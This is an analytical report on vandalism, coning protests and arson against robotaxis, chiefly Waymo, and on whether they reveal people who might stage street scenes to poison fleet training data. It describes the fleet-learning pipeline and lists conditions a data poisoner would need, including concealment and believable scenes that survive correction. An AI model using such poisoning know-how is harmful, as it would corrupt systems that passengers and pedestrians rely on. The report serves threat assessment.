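# Public interference with robotaxis and what it shows about who would stage scenes to mislead a fleet

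## Staged scenes, fleet learning and what interference could reveal

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers with no human driver. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs one of the largest fleets. In February 2026 it had about 3,000 cars and gave more than 400,000 rides a week, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). By November it had 4,488 cars (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

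Some people have put traffic cones on robotaxis, slashed their tyres, burned them, boxed them in and apparently faked collisions with them. Interference here means any act meant to stop, damage, test, trick or exploit a robotaxi on the street.

Robotaxis also record their surroundings, and companies use some of the recordings to improve the software that drives every car in the fleet. In principle, someone could stage a scene for a car to record and so teach the fleet something false. A staged scene is a traffic situation that someone arranges so that a car encounters it as if it were real. A motivated manipulator is a person or group that wants to change how a fleet behaves and is willing to stage scenes to do it. Interference with robotaxis is well documented, but it is much less clear whether any of it points to motivated manipulators.

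### Why a robotaxi is easy to stop

*Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (The Star, 2026, reprinted from The New York Times) explains that engineers design self-driving cars to stop when a person is close by, and that people can exploit this. The car brakes and waits for the way to clear. If it cannot proceed, or the software cannot decide what to do, the car asks for help from remote assistance, the company staff who advise stuck cars from a distance.

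Remote staff can usually only give advice. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), sent to Senator Edward Markey, describes staff at a driverless-truck company who supply information and suggestions while the truck's software keeps control. Waymo's letter to Markey describes a similar arrangement, in which a worker might suggest a path around an obstacle and the car can reject it. Workers' answers arrive within seconds on average. Waymo had about 70 such workers on duty at any time in February 2026, roughly one for every 43 cars. Tesla's staff can also drive a car directly, but only as a last resort and at no more than 10 miles per hour.

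The car can refuse bad advice, but it does not always do so. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a March 2026 report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign out, after a remote worker had supplied wrong information.

Remote assistance may not help at all when a hostile person is beside the car. In January 2026 a man in San Francisco punched the windows of a Waymo with three passengers inside, tried to lift it and threatened to kill them. Waymo's support line told the passengers that it would not direct the car away while someone stood near it. The attack lasted about six minutes, until bystanders cheering the man on distracted him and he moved far enough away for the car to drive off. SFist (2026), a local news site, described the dilemma behind Waymo's policy, which is that a car pulling away from an attacker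 might hit the attacker or a passer-by. Four months later two men smashed a Waymo's windscreen in front of a passenger, Sherman Watson. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the car stood still for around ten minutes.

Someone can also come and drive a stuck car away. Waymo tells riders on a help page that roadside staff will reach a stranded car within a few minutes and drive it. Police can do this too. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes an officer who took about 30 seconds to get into a Waymo and nearly a minute more, in contact with the company, to switch off the automated system and drive the car into a garage. Many stuck cars at once are a bigger problem. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent so many requests for confirmation at dark traffic lights that a backlog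 delayed the answers, according to a company statement that Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, reproduced.

One person with no knowledge of software can stop a robotaxi, so a stopped car isn't evidence of much skill or planning. But the cars aren't consistently cautious. Waymo's November recalls covered cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals and cars that drove into closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least eight freeway incidents between October 1 and November 6. Waymo changed the software on November 6, and a few days later three more cars entered lanes that road crews had closed with cones.

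### From a street recording to new software

Fleet learning means using recordings from many deployed cars to train software that all of those cars then run. Waymo describes its version in two blog posts, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) and *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

The cars first record their surroundings over millions of miles a week, using cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A program that Waymo calls the Critic then goes through the driving logs and flags moments when the car drove badly, perhaps by breaking a traffic rule or braking uncomfortably. Waymo also uses feedback from riders and communities to identify what needs work. It extracts the relevant data, and labelling programs sort it into categories.

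Waymo then generates better alternatives to what the car did in the moments the Critic flagged, and uses them as training data. It tests the retrained software in simulated traffic, where the Critic checks that the fault is gone. Waymo releases the software only after its safety review finds no unreasonable risk. After release, a separate onboard program still checks every path the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo also trains the software in the simulator with rewards and penalties, so street recordings are only part of what it learns from.

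The correction step makes it harder to mislead the fleet through training. Suppose protesters strand fifty cars with cones for ten minutes each. The Critic would presumably flag all fifty as poor driving, and the training examples would then show a car getting out of that situation, so the protesters would have helped Waymo build a car that is harder to strand. To do damage through training, a staged scene has to make the *corrected* behaviour wrong. That requires misleading whatever process determines what the car should have done, which is much harder than misleading the car for a minute.

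Neither post mentions staged scenes, or gives the share of recordings that gets through selection.

### One cone, four aims

People who interfere with a robotaxi can want quite different things:

- to stop a car now
- to damage it
- to gain something from it
- to change what later cars learn

Only the last is training-data poisoning, deliberately putting misleading examples into the data a system learns from. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists the usual methods, including injecting, deleting or altering data. Most of these require some access to the company's files or data links. Someone staging a scene could inject data from the street without that access, because the car itself would record the false example and bring it back to the company.

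Leaving a traffic cone on a robotaxi's hood, known as coning, became a form of organised protest. If the person's aim is to stop the car, they succeed as soon as it stays put, and they can watch it happen. If the aim is damage, the cone only holds the car still while somebody damages the tyres.

A person who wants to gain something uses the stopped car to pressure whoever is inside. People have done this without cones. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported that two men stood in front of a Waymo in 2024 and asked the woman inside for her phone number. In Los Angeles, five men on e-bikes surrounded another Waymo, banged on the windows and demanded that the passenger open up, then left after about five minutes.

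If the person wants later cars to learn something false about cones, such as that a cone in the road means nothing, stopping this car achieves nothing by itself. The recording would have to enter training and teach the wrong lesson, so that another car behaves differently weeks or months later. One cone would hardly be enough. The person would need to create a pattern that Waymo mistakes for ordinary traffic.

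A photograph of the hood would look the same in all four cases, so the person's aim has to be inferred from other evidence, such as what they said, whether they came back and whether they hid. The effects don't show the aim either. A recording of a protester's cone may well end up in a training set, but it isn't data poisoning if nobody meant it to mislead.

*Bait and Switch* (Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) showed that changing only the surroundings in a driving simulator could teach a traffic-light classifier a false cue, even when every label was correct. The experiment targeted a single classifier during retraining, which is far simpler than a fleet with a Critic and a release process.

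### What a poisoner would need

Six conditions separate someone who merely interferes from someone who could poison fleet data from the street.

1. A wish for lasting effect. A person who only wants this car to stop has no reason to care what happens to the recording.
2. Knowledge that the company trains on recordings. Without it, nobody would think of performing for the cameras. The knowledge is easy to get, since Waymo publishes the outline, but a person has to go looking for it.
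3. Ability to make a believable scene. Waymo's cars combine three kinds of sensor, so a trick that works on a camera may fail against lidar or radar. The scene must also survive labelling and correction.
4. Repetition. One odd event is a speck in millions of miles a week. How many bad examples it would take is a separate and difficult matter.
5. Concealment. A company that recognises a scene as staged can throw the recording away, or use it to teach the cars about tricks.
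6. Patience with a delayed and invisible result. The effect, if any, arrives with a later release, and nobody announces it. Waymo refused even to give Watson the footage of the attack on his own ride. A manipulator who did notice a change on the road could not easily tell its cause, because the company keeps altering the software for its own reasons, as it did on November 6.

Repeating staged scenes makes it harder to stay hidden, because each one gives the cameras another chance to record the same people. Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* cites a police report that ties one man to at least 30 eggings since September 2026, some of them with cones or his own Toyota blocking the robotaxi. Police have photographs and video of him and have traced the Toyota.

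The conditions apply to an actor, meaning the person or group behind one or more incidents, and different members of a group can meet different conditions. For example, one member who understands training could direct several who only know where to stand. A motivated manipulator can also fail most of the conditions. Someone who misunderstands fleet learning might stage scenes for months and change nothing, but would still count in any estimate of how often people try to mislead a fleet.

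### What the evidence can and cannot show

Interference shows that some people act against fleets and that a few do so repeatedly. It is less clear whether it also shows who would meet all six conditions.

Existing research offers little direct help. Grosse and Alahi reviewed more than 170 papers for *A qualitative AI security risk assessment of autonomous vehicles* (2024) and named training-time attacks among the areas that need more study.

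A lack of known cases would offer little reassurance, because an act becomes known only if somebody notices it, recognises it as deliberate and makes it public. The chance of this, the detection probability, is close to one for a burning car but could be close to zero for a well-staged scene. The public record therefore heavily overrepresents people who did not hide, and hiding is one of the six conditions. That leaves several kinds of indirect evidence.

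- Press accounts describe what people did and sometimes quote their reasons, but they favour the dramatic, and one story can turn up in several places. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599* (2026), which covers the attack on Watson's car, rests on a single newspaper article.
- Police and court files can tie many incidents to one actor. They exist only where somebody pursued the case. In Watson's, Barmann writes, police could not seek a warrant for the footage unless Waymo wanted to press charges.
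- Crash reports come from the companies under the Standing General Order, a US order that requires them to report crashes of automated vehicles to the road safety regulator, NHTSA. Waymo says it does not redact its narratives, so outsiders can look for collisions that seem arranged. The reports cannot establish motive, and a stopped car with no crash leaves no trace in them.
- Counts of incidents give a sense of scale, though 30 incidents may be one man with eggs. There is no good figure for how often cars get stuck in the first place, since all seven companies that Markey's office asked refused to disclose how often remote staff step in.
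- Surveys reach people who have never touched a robotaxi and ask what they would do. Answering a question costs nothing, and staging scenes for months does.
- Experiments show whether people take advantage of a cautious car when they get the chance. A short session cannot show who would keep at it in secret, with no sign that it was working.

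## Organised protest with traffic cones

In July 2023, Safe Street Rebel, an anonymous group of San Francisco activists, began asking people to put traffic cones on robotaxis. Only Waymo and General Motors' Cruise ran driverless taxis in the city then. Several reporters went out at night with the activists, so there are first-hand accounts of what they did and why they said they did it.

Safe Street Rebel wants fewer cars of any kind and more walking, cycling and public transport. Broke-Ass Stuart's *Safe Street Rebel*, a profile on a local website, traces the group to 2021, when the mayor reopened the Great Highway to cars. It has no leader or paid staff, and members sometimes learn of its actions from the news. The group was staging street theatre well before it turned to robotaxis. In 2022, according to Mission Local (2023), a San Francisco news site, members blocked cars parked in bike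 lanes and held signs reading "So sorry, just a minute".

The group didn't invent coning. In Disconnect's *Stopping robotaxis with traffic cones*, one activist said that a couple of members noticed a robotaxi disabled by a cone during Critical Mass, a mass bicycle ride. They had been looking for a way to protest against driverless cars, and cones were easy to find and looked striking. The activist didn't say who had put that cone there.

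### The Week of Cone

On July 5 the group announced a "Week of Cone" online. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) quotes the instructions in the group's TikTok video: find a cone, "gently place it on the car's hood" and make sure the car is empty. The group also said in the video that anyone could do it and that it was fun. A written version on Twitter, which appears in The Drive's *Grumpy Locals Are Sabotaging Cruise and Waymo Robotaxis With Traffic Cones*, also specified an empty car. Some people apparently sent the group pictures of their own conings, but TechCrunch could not tell how many, according to its report reproduced in Slashdot's *Robotaxi Haters In San Francisco Are Disabling the AVs With Traffic Cones*.

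Mission Local's reporter joined four members on bicycles on July 8, their fourth night out that week. They waited on streets where robotaxis often passed, with abandoned cones in their baskets, and stopped three cars in about an hour. They also tried to cone a Waymo with dark windows, but a woman was inside and swore at them. They then agreed to call out "clear" once they were sure a car was empty. They told the reporter that their enemies were cars, not the people in them, and that they avoided bus stops and cars in the middle of an intersection.

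The activists seem to have followed their rule about passengers. *Anonymous protesters immobilize driverless cars using traffic cones* (Kerr, 2023), a late August report for the US broadcaster NPR, described activists who ran at a car with cones, saw people in it and wished them good night. They then coned an empty Waymo. The men who trapped passengers to get a phone number or to frighten them behaved quite differently.

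Nobody has published a total for the campaign. By its own count, the group stopped about ten cars on its best night that first week. Members sometimes recognised a Cruise they had already stopped, because each one had a name. The Star's *San Francisco’s race for robo-taxis cleaves sharp divide over safety* (2023), an AFP story, put the number at dozens in a week. A week later, KPIX's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* (2023) put it at dozens in two weeks, and in August NPR put it at dozens over a few months. These estimates are too imprecise to show whether coning became more or less frequent. Carlist's *Grassroots Movement Rebels Against Robotaxis In San Francisco* (2023) reports that both companies declined to say how often it happened.

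Even the protesters' best night affected only a small part of the fleet. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* (2023), the written version of the NPR report, says that Waymo had about 100 cars out at any time and Cruise had 300 out at night. Ten stopped cars would be about one in forty of the cars out at night. Cruise told Taylor that the cones had little impact on its fleet.

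### Why the car stayed put

When an activist set a cone on the hood, the car turned on its hazard lights and stopped where it was. Why it did so is less clear. Mission Local said the cars treated cones as signs of an emergency, and Kerr said the cone confused the sensors. Waymo said the activists misunderstood how its cars worked, but neither company answered NPR's questions about the cause.

Ziwen Wan, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, told KQED that ordinary objects near the road could make driving software behave badly, partly because its designers make it extremely cautious. A car may then refuse to drive even when driving would be safe. Wan's findings came from open-source software, though, not Waymo's or Cruise's. Cones may stop the cars simply because a cone signals that a car should not drive into the space ahead, and one on the hood is always in that space.

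Accounts also differ on how the car got free. KPIX reported that it stayed stuck until a technician came to reset it. The San Francisco Standard, as reposted by World Culture Pictorial, wrote that removing the cone was enough. Either way, somebody had to walk up to the car, and the activists told Mission Local that company staff could arrive within ten minutes. Coning therefore took up staff time and blocked a lane for a while, but did no lasting damage.

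### Grievances and a vote

The campaign aimed to influence a vote scheduled for July 13 by the California Public Utilities Commission, which decides whether robotaxi companies may charge fares. The vote was on whether to let Cruise and Waymo sell driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. At the time, Cruise could charge only between 10pm and 6am, and Waymo could not charge at all without a human driver in the car. TechCrunch described the cones as an attempt to get more angry residents to send the commission written comments.

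The commission then moved the vote to August 10, and the group told Disconnect that the delay was a sign the campaign was working. That claim is hard to accept fully, because the commission had already postponed the vote once, from June, before the first cone video appeared. In August the commission approved the expansion by three votes to one. San Francisco (2023) objected in a motion that Cruise could now expand with no limit on area, hours or fleet size, and asked the commission to suspend the decision. A crash, rather than the campaign, seems to have restrained Cruise that month. About a week after the vote, one of its cars collided with a fire engine, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles had the company halve its fleet.

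Activists complained that robotaxis blocked buses and emergency vehicles, filmed people without their consent and used the city as a test site without its agreement. The Disconnect interviewee also expected robotaxis to add to traffic, as Uber and Lyft had. Both companies had promised to reduce it, but a 2020 county report found that they had caused most of the city's new congestion.

The fire department gave the strongest support to the complaint about emergencies. Its chief, Jeanine Nicholson, told the Washington Post in early July that crews had logged 66 incidents with robotaxis since May 2022. Cars had run over hoses, blocked fire engines and driven into active fire scenes. Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues (2023) presented the city's case at the commission's August 7 hearing in *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders*. Nicholson cited 55 written reports at the hearing, according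 to Transport Topics' *Cruise, Waymo Face Pivotal Vote in San Francisco*.

News outlets disagreed about the period that the 55 reports covered. SFist's *Cops, Firefighters, and of Course Taxi Drivers Tee Off on Self-Driving Robotaxis* (2023) gave it as a little over a year, KQED as six months and The Independent as 2023. The two shorter periods fit better with the earlier figure of 66, because a running total from May 2022 could hardly have fallen from 66 to 55 in a month. The Disconnect interviewee instead gave too short a period for the 66 incidents, placing them all in 2023.

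Mission Local (2023) found in a separate article that most of the reports dated from May 2023 onwards. Crews filed them on a form called "Unusual Occurrence", which the department renamed "Autonomous Vehicle Incident" in June. The rise does not mean that each car was getting worse, because the companies were putting more cars on the street and crews were probably also becoming more willing to report incidents. Still, the totals are evidence that the activists did not make the problem up. After the vote, Nicholson said that such incidents were increasing (City and County of San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks reprieve from CPUC decision allowing unfettered autonomous vehicle expansion*).

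The companies responded mostly by defending their safety records. Both told NPR that they had driven millions of driverless miles without a human death or life-threatening injury. Waymo called coning vandalism and said it would report interference to the police. Cruise pointed to its free rides for late-night workers and the two million meals it had delivered to people short of food, and warned that the cones could cause congestion.

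Cruise had a point about congestion, because the protest made more cars stall in the road, which was the problem the activists were protesting against. The city's transport agency opposed the expansion, but it also said it did not endorse anything that put more disabled robotaxis on the streets.

### Reporters as invited guests

Reporters from Mission Local and NPR watched activists stop cars, so there is little doubt about how coning worked or that a small group could do it repeatedly. For the totals and the motives, reporters relied on what the group chose to tell them. By July 8, one of the group's tweets had about 4.6 million views, and about 35 news outlets had asked for interviews. Members took turns responding and turned down Fox News twice.

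There were also fewer independent observations than articles. KQED and the radio station KAXE both carried NPR's report on the same outing, Slashdot copied TechCrunch, and World Culture Pictorial copied a Slate article that quoted the Standard. Some of the later coverage was wrong on basic points. Electrek's *How an orange cone has become the symbol of opposition* (2023) presented coning as a reaction to the August vote, although the group had posted its instructions five weeks earlier.

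Safe Street Rebel was almost certain to be detected because its activists publicised their own actions, so the coverage doesn't show how many quieter groups exist. Because the group has no leader, a spokesman could describe the motives of the people he knew, but not those of everyone who used a cone.

### What the activists said they wanted

The most immediate aim was publicity. An organiser told Kerr that a cone on a robotaxi was "a funny image that could captivate people", because a common object had stopped a machine that had cost billions to develop. Another member told Mission Local that even supporters of robotaxis found it funny.

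The activists hoped the attention would influence the regulator. An unofficial spokesman using the pseudonym John told KPIX that the group wanted more public debate and for regulators to listen to the people affected. Some members went further. One told the Standard that robotaxis should be off the city's streets "or very limited". Another, whom AFP called Alex, said that all cars were bad, whoever or whatever was driving.

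No activist in these interviews talks about corrupting the cars' software or the data it learns from, though two remarks come fairly close. Members compared coning to the "original notion of hacking", by which they seem to have meant using a system in a way its makers hadn't planned for. An organiser also complained to Kerr that residents had become "unwilling beta testers", which implies some awareness that the companies were learning from the streets. But the organiser was objecting to the lack of consent, and the group responded by pressuring the commission.

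This silence is slight evidence that the group was not trying to mislead the fleet, because many members worked in technology. Carlist quotes a spokesman called Andy, a 27-year-old programmer, who said the group was sceptical of technology "because we work with it". People like this could have grasped fleet learning quickly, and they still chose a stunt with a cone. But anyone who hoped to mislead the fleet would have had good reason not to tell a reporter.

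### Hiding faces, showing cones

The group could clearly cone cars repeatedly. It could stop several a night, learned where they drove, and recruited strangers through a video. A few dozen conings would still be a tiny share of what the fleets recorded that summer, but a larger campaign could have used the same method.

The activists also wanted a lasting effect on what robotaxis did in San Francisco, and they expected the law to bring it about. Changing the software would not have helped them and could have hurt their campaign, since training on coned cars would probably have made the fleet harder to strand.

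Members knew that the cars filmed constantly and often said so, but they talked about the footage as surveillance that could end up with the police. It is not documented whether they also knew that companies used the footage for training, though the software engineers among them probably did.

The protesters did not try to make the scene believable. Cones don't normally end up on car hoods in traffic, and the car's cameras would presumably have recorded a masked person running up with one. Anyone reviewing the recording would recognise it as a prank at once.

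The activists wore masks to hide their identities because it was unclear whether coning was legal, but they publicised the coning itself as widely as they could. Someone trying to poison a fleet's training data would have little need to hide their name, but would have to keep the company from realising that the scenes were staged. The more people saw a coning, the better it worked as protest, and the easier it became for Waymo or Cruise to recognise the next one and keep it out of the training data.

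A group could get around this conflict by staging scenes in secret for months and announcing it afterwards, when it would embarrass the company most. That would take a lot of patience, whereas coning rewarded people immediately. The hazard lights flashed, passers-by cheered, and the activists took their pictures and rode off. The activists were patient with politics and carried on after the commission postponed the vote, but they could follow the vote in the news. They would have had no way to see how a recording affected next year's software.

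Open protest would probably give a hidden manipulator poor cover. With dozens of pranksters about, one more odd scene involving a cone might attract little notice, but a company whose cars are stopped with cones every night has every reason to treat recordings with cones in them as suspect.

### After the vote

Cruise said that conings fell sharply after August 10. Its spokeswoman, Hannah Lindow, told reporters that they had been "tied to that moment" and would die out. The company gave no figures and had an obvious interest in reporting a decline. Andy replied that the coning was "definitely not over", and the activists Kerr followed were still coning cars at the end of the month. Any decline would fit a campaign about a vote. Someone trying to influence training data would have had no reason to ease off after August 10, and might have tried harder with more cars about to arrive.

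The police department told reporters that it knew of no arrests for coning, so fear of prosecution probably doesn't explain a decline.

The group carried on. The Broke-Ass Stuart profile, which looks back on 2023, gives the rules for coning in the present tense: nothing physically dangerous, no cars with people inside and no bus routes. By June 2025, two organisers interviewed for Gazetteer SF's *The robotaxis are scared* were stressing concerns about surveillance, and one compared Waymos to drones on the ground. The article reports no new conings. Other opponents have protested without interfering with the cars. Local News Matters' *Waymo has got to go* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a taxi driver with more than forty years' experience and a few others rallied outside a Waymo depot under their own names.

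It isn't publicly known whether either company changed how its cars respond to a cone on the hood. Cones placed on the road around a Waymo can still trap it. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) describes how the Denver egg-thrower did this. Waymo can't easily train its cars to ignore cones on the road, because the cars need to stay out of places that road crews have coned off.

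## Crowd attacks and arson

Placing a cone on a robotaxi doesn't damage it, but on a few occasions crowds have done serious damage. In June 2025, protesters in Los Angeles burned several Waymos in one afternoon. A crowd that is already celebrating or rioting may attack whatever is closest, and an empty car is an easy target, so these fires may not show how much people hate robotaxis.

### A fire at Lunar New Year

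On February 10, 2024, thousands of people were out in San Francisco's Chinatown for the first day of the Lunar New Year. *14-year-old boy suspected of setting fire to SF Chinatown robotaxi* (De Pacina, 2024) reports that a Waymo dropped off a passenger near the corner of Jackson Street and Grant Avenue shortly before 9pm. A crowd then surrounded the empty car. *Videos show San Francisco crowd destroying Waymo robotaxi* (Mollman, 2024) describes people cheering as someone began to break the windows with a skateboard. Others sprayed graffiti on the car, and fireworks thrown inside set it on fire. Firefighters heard that about ten people had taken part. Nobody was hurt.

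The police gave the case to their arson task force, which identified a 14-year-old boy as the suspect. The San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Autonomous Vehicle Arson Update 24-034* (2024) says that officers searched his home on March 27 and seized evidence, and that prosecutors filed charges. As Quartz noted, the video shows many people wrecking the car, so the charges cover only a small part of what the crowd did.

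Mollman wrote the next day that it was hard to tell whether a celebration had got out of hand or people had acted out of malice towards robotaxis. There was cause for ill feeling, because four months earlier officials had suspended Cruise's licence after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian 20 feet. But people already had fireworks for the holiday, and the car had turned up because a passenger wanted to go there. In the City of San Francisco's *Mayor London Breed on the Arson Incident of an Autonomous Vehicle* (2024), the mayor called the fire an isolated incident.

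### Los Angeles in 2025

In the next well-known attack, in January 2025, a group in the Beverly Grove area of Los Angeles broke the windows of an empty Waymo, tore off a door and took the Jaguar emblems, but didn't set the car on fire. Slashdot's *Bad Week for Unoccupied Waymo Cars* quotes a local news report that the car was so badly damaged it had to be towed. It isn't known what prompted the attack or who took part. The group seems more likely to have taken the emblems as souvenirs than as a protest against self-driving cars, since they are the carmaker's badges and not Waymo's.

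On February 4, a protest outside Los Angeles City Hall turned unruly, and some marchers spray-painted property along South Broadway. The Los Angeles Police Department's *Felony Vandalism Suspect Arrested During Recent Protest NR25024jl* (2025) lists a Waymo and a UPS delivery truck among the vandalised property.

The largest attack came on Sunday, June 8, during protests against immigration raids by US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). According to a Los Angeles Times account relayed by OODA Loop, protesters spilled onto a freeway at about 3:30pm, and at about 5pm some of them reached five Waymos lined up on Los Angeles Street. They slashed the tyres, smashed the windows, sprayed anti-ICE slogans on the cars and set three on fire. One person appeared to use a makeshift flamethrower, and others threw rental scooters into the flames, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rioters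 set several Waymo vehicles on fire in Los Angeles* (2025).

Other outlets counted more fires. KTVU's *Cop cars, Waymos lit on fire amid anti-ICE protests in Los Angeles* and several later reports put the number at around five. The lower figure may come from earlier in the evening. *At least 6 Waymo autonomous vehicles have been vandalized amid anti-ICE protests* (Mathews, 2025) reports that Waymo counted at least six damaged cars. Passengers had already got out, and no riders or employees were hurt. Firefighters let the cars burn out because the batteries were giving off toxic gas.

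It is still unclear how five robotaxis ended up together beside a riot. Gitlin (2025) wrote in *Protesters summon, burn Waymo robotaxis in Los Angeles after ICE raids* that protesters had summoned them. Waymo denied this, saying the cars were already in the area and nobody had hailed them in order to vandalise them, according to FOX LA's *Waymo cars set on fire as Los Angeles immigration raids protests continue* (2025). However, the same article describes a group "apparently waiting for those cars". 404 Media's *Waymo Pauses Service in Downtown LA Neighborhood* (2025) said that nobody outside the company knew. A row of cars could form because people ordered them, or because one car stopped for the crowd and the others queued behind it. Waymo could settle the matter from its ride records, but it has an interest in the answer.

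### Two men in the Marina

Two men attacked a Waymo carrying Sherman Watson late at night on May 9, 2026. There was no crowd, and the attack wasn't connected to an event. The AI Incident Database places it at Pierce and Lombard streets, in San Francisco's Marina District. The men stopped the car, one of them by grabbing its bumper, then smashed the windows and climbed on it. Watson, who was in the front passenger seat, reported a possible cut from the glass and later sought therapy. Barmann writes that Watson couldn't even sound the horn. The police classified the attack as "malicious mischief" and apparently made no arrest.

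The two men's motive is unknown. The car was not unattended, since Watson was sitting behind the windscreen as they broke it. It may still have been an easy target, because the road was otherwise empty and a human driver would probably have driven off.

No crowd seems to have burned a robotaxi between July and early December 2026. An empty Waymo caught fire in San Francisco on July 4, but it had driven through a lit firework, according to *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (Maxwell, 2026). A week later, a man acting alone attacked a Waymo in East Hollywood in the early afternoon while a bystander filmed, and police arrested him, according to *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026). One man also appears to be responsible for the Denver eggings.

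### Target or nearest object

*Why Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Became a Target of Protesters in Los Angeles* (de Guzman and Sutherland, 2025) collected the main reasons people offered for why the crowd might have singled out Waymos. The Wall Street Journal reported that the protesters wanted to block traffic, though any large vehicle would have served that purpose. Social media users said that protesters saw the cars as part of police surveillance. That suspicion had some basis, because two months earlier 404 Media had reported that the city's police obtained footage from a Waymo while investigating a hit-and-run. Elise Joshi, a climate and labour organiser, complained that politicians were using Waymo as an excuse to cut public transport.

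Safe Street Rebel, the group behind the coning campaign, also saw the fires as a reaction to the cars themselves. An organiser called Austin told Gazetteer SF that there was clearly "significant opposition or dissatisfaction to Waymos". But a Waymo spokesman said the company had "no reason to believe" that anyone had specifically targeted its cars, according to eWeek's *Waymo Robotaxis Torched in LA Protests*. Each side favoured the explanation that suited it, and none of these people is known to have helped light the fires.

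The slogans written on the cars are better evidence. Those reported were about ICE, the subject of the protest, and people who had come to attack Waymo or its cameras would probably have written about those instead. The city's police chief, Jim McDonnell, also said the crowds included people who go to demonstrations of any kind to cause trouble, and they wouldn't need a grievance against robotaxis to attack one.

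The other property that people damaged that weekend is harder to interpret. Protesters attacked highway patrol cars, which makes sense at a protest about law enforcement and isn't evidence of how they felt about technology. They also vandalised dumpsters. The Lime rental scooters fit either explanation, since they were lying unattended in the street and belonged to a technology company. Mathews thought people might have damaged both the scooters and the Waymos only because they were nearby. The UPS truck in February is clearer evidence of opportunism, because people don't usually think of a delivery truck as a surveillance robot. The best test would be whether the June crowd passed ordinary parked cars without damaging them, but reporters don't seem to have recorded that.

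The occasion probably explains why crowds attacked anything in Chinatown and at the two protests, and the lack of a driver helps explain why they chose a robotaxi. Burning an occupied car could kill someone, and most people in a crowd would presumably not do that. Joshi made a similar point after the June fires, writing that "There is no human element to Waymo". Samuel Sinyangwe, a racial justice organiser, asked whether people would demand justice for robot dogs next. A person can find a burning robotaxi acceptable, or even funny, without caring much about robotaxis.

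Some attacks by individuals show hostility to the technology more clearly. One of the passengers trapped in San Francisco in January 2026 told The Star that the attacker did not appear to be on drugs and seemed overcome with anger at the self-driving car. But most Los Angeles residents apparently liked the cars, according to an article from The Verge that techyes copied. The fires are therefore a poor guide to how many people hold a lasting grudge against robotaxis, which is the first thing a motivated manipulator would need.

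### What the cameras keep

In a crowd attack, a stopped car films people closing in, probably with their faces or masks in view, until someone breaks the cameras. Five cars in a row would also have filmed one another. However, Scientific American's *Thermal Runaway Explains Why Waymo Cars Burned So Completely* (2025) describes battery fires hotter than 1,000°C that vaporised much of the cars. The fires would presumably also have destroyed any recordings still stored on board.

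Even if the footage survived and reached the training system, it would be hard to learn anything false from it. The car stood still because people were around it, which is normally right. A corrected version might show it leaving earlier or taking another street, which would also be sensible in a riot. A manipulator would want to teach the system something false, such as that people standing at a kerb never step out, and footage of a burning car would not teach that.

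The fires are also extremely rare. Crowds are known to have burned perhaps half a dozen cars since early 2024. Waymo knows which cars it lost, so its staff could find and remove every one of these recordings by hand. They would have good reason to look, because the police may want the footage as evidence. Waymo told 404 Media that it hands over data when it receives a valid legal request, usually a warrant, subpoena or court order.

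Whether protesters in Los Angeles summoned the cars is disputed, but it matters more for deception than the fires do. If they did, they used a simple way to get a robotaxi to a chosen place at a chosen time. Someone who wanted to stage a quiet, believable scene could do the same without a crowd. But ordering a ride requires an account, and a customer whose rides kept running into strange situations would leave a record.

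### Withdrawing cars and looking for culprits

Waymo's immediate response in June 2025 was to remove its cars from downtown Los Angeles with guidance from the police, according to Carrier Management (2025), and prevent them from driving back in. Service continued in the rest of the city. A police spokesman seemed less involved, telling LAist that "We saw the vehicle fires on TV just as everyone else did". In San Francisco, which had similar protests, Waymo and Zoox, which was still testing its robotaxis, kept their cars away from protest areas for a second day. NBC News' *Why Waymo cars became sitting ducks during the L.A. protests* reports that Waymo's app warned customers that local events might affect pick-up times and routes.

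The crowd's violence led the company's managers to change where the fleet drove within about a day, with no need to influence training data. The withdrawal was temporary, and there is no sign that the arsonists intended it. Still, someone who wanted robotaxis out of a neighbourhood could see that open violence brings a quick and visible result.

Prosecutors charged many people over the Los Angeles protests, but none of the cases they publicised involved a robotaxi. The Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office's *District Attorney Hochman Announces Additional Charges Filed in Connection to Immigration Protests* (2025) announced charges against 30 people on June 17. The only arson case it describes concerns a highway patrol car. By July 1 the number charged had passed 40, and none of the cases described in the Office's *Additional Charges Filed in Connection to Immigration Protests* (2025)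 involves a Waymo. Both announcements describe only some of the cases, so someone may have been charged over the robotaxis without being mentioned. The Justice Department announced that the FBI was also looking for unidentified people wanted for arson, but it isn't clear which fires this referred to.

The attack on the highway patrol that same evening had much clearer consequences. Ismael Vega, who threw rocks and burning debris at officers trapped under an overpass, was sentenced to 37 months in federal prison and ordered to pay $253,415, according to the Justice Department (2026). The five burned Waymos were probably worth more than that, at least $750,000 in total, since Mathews cites analysts who put the cost of each car between $150,000 and $200,000. Waymo declined to give a total.

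There is no sign that Waymo sued anyone for damages over the Chinatown or Los Angeles attacks. To sue, it would first have to identify who did what in the crowd, and many of the people around the burning cars in Los Angeles wore masks. A lone repeat attacker is easier to catch. De Guzman and Sutherland note that in July 2024 a man in San Francisco faced charges of slashing the tyres of 17 Waymos.

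## Police and court files on repeat offenders

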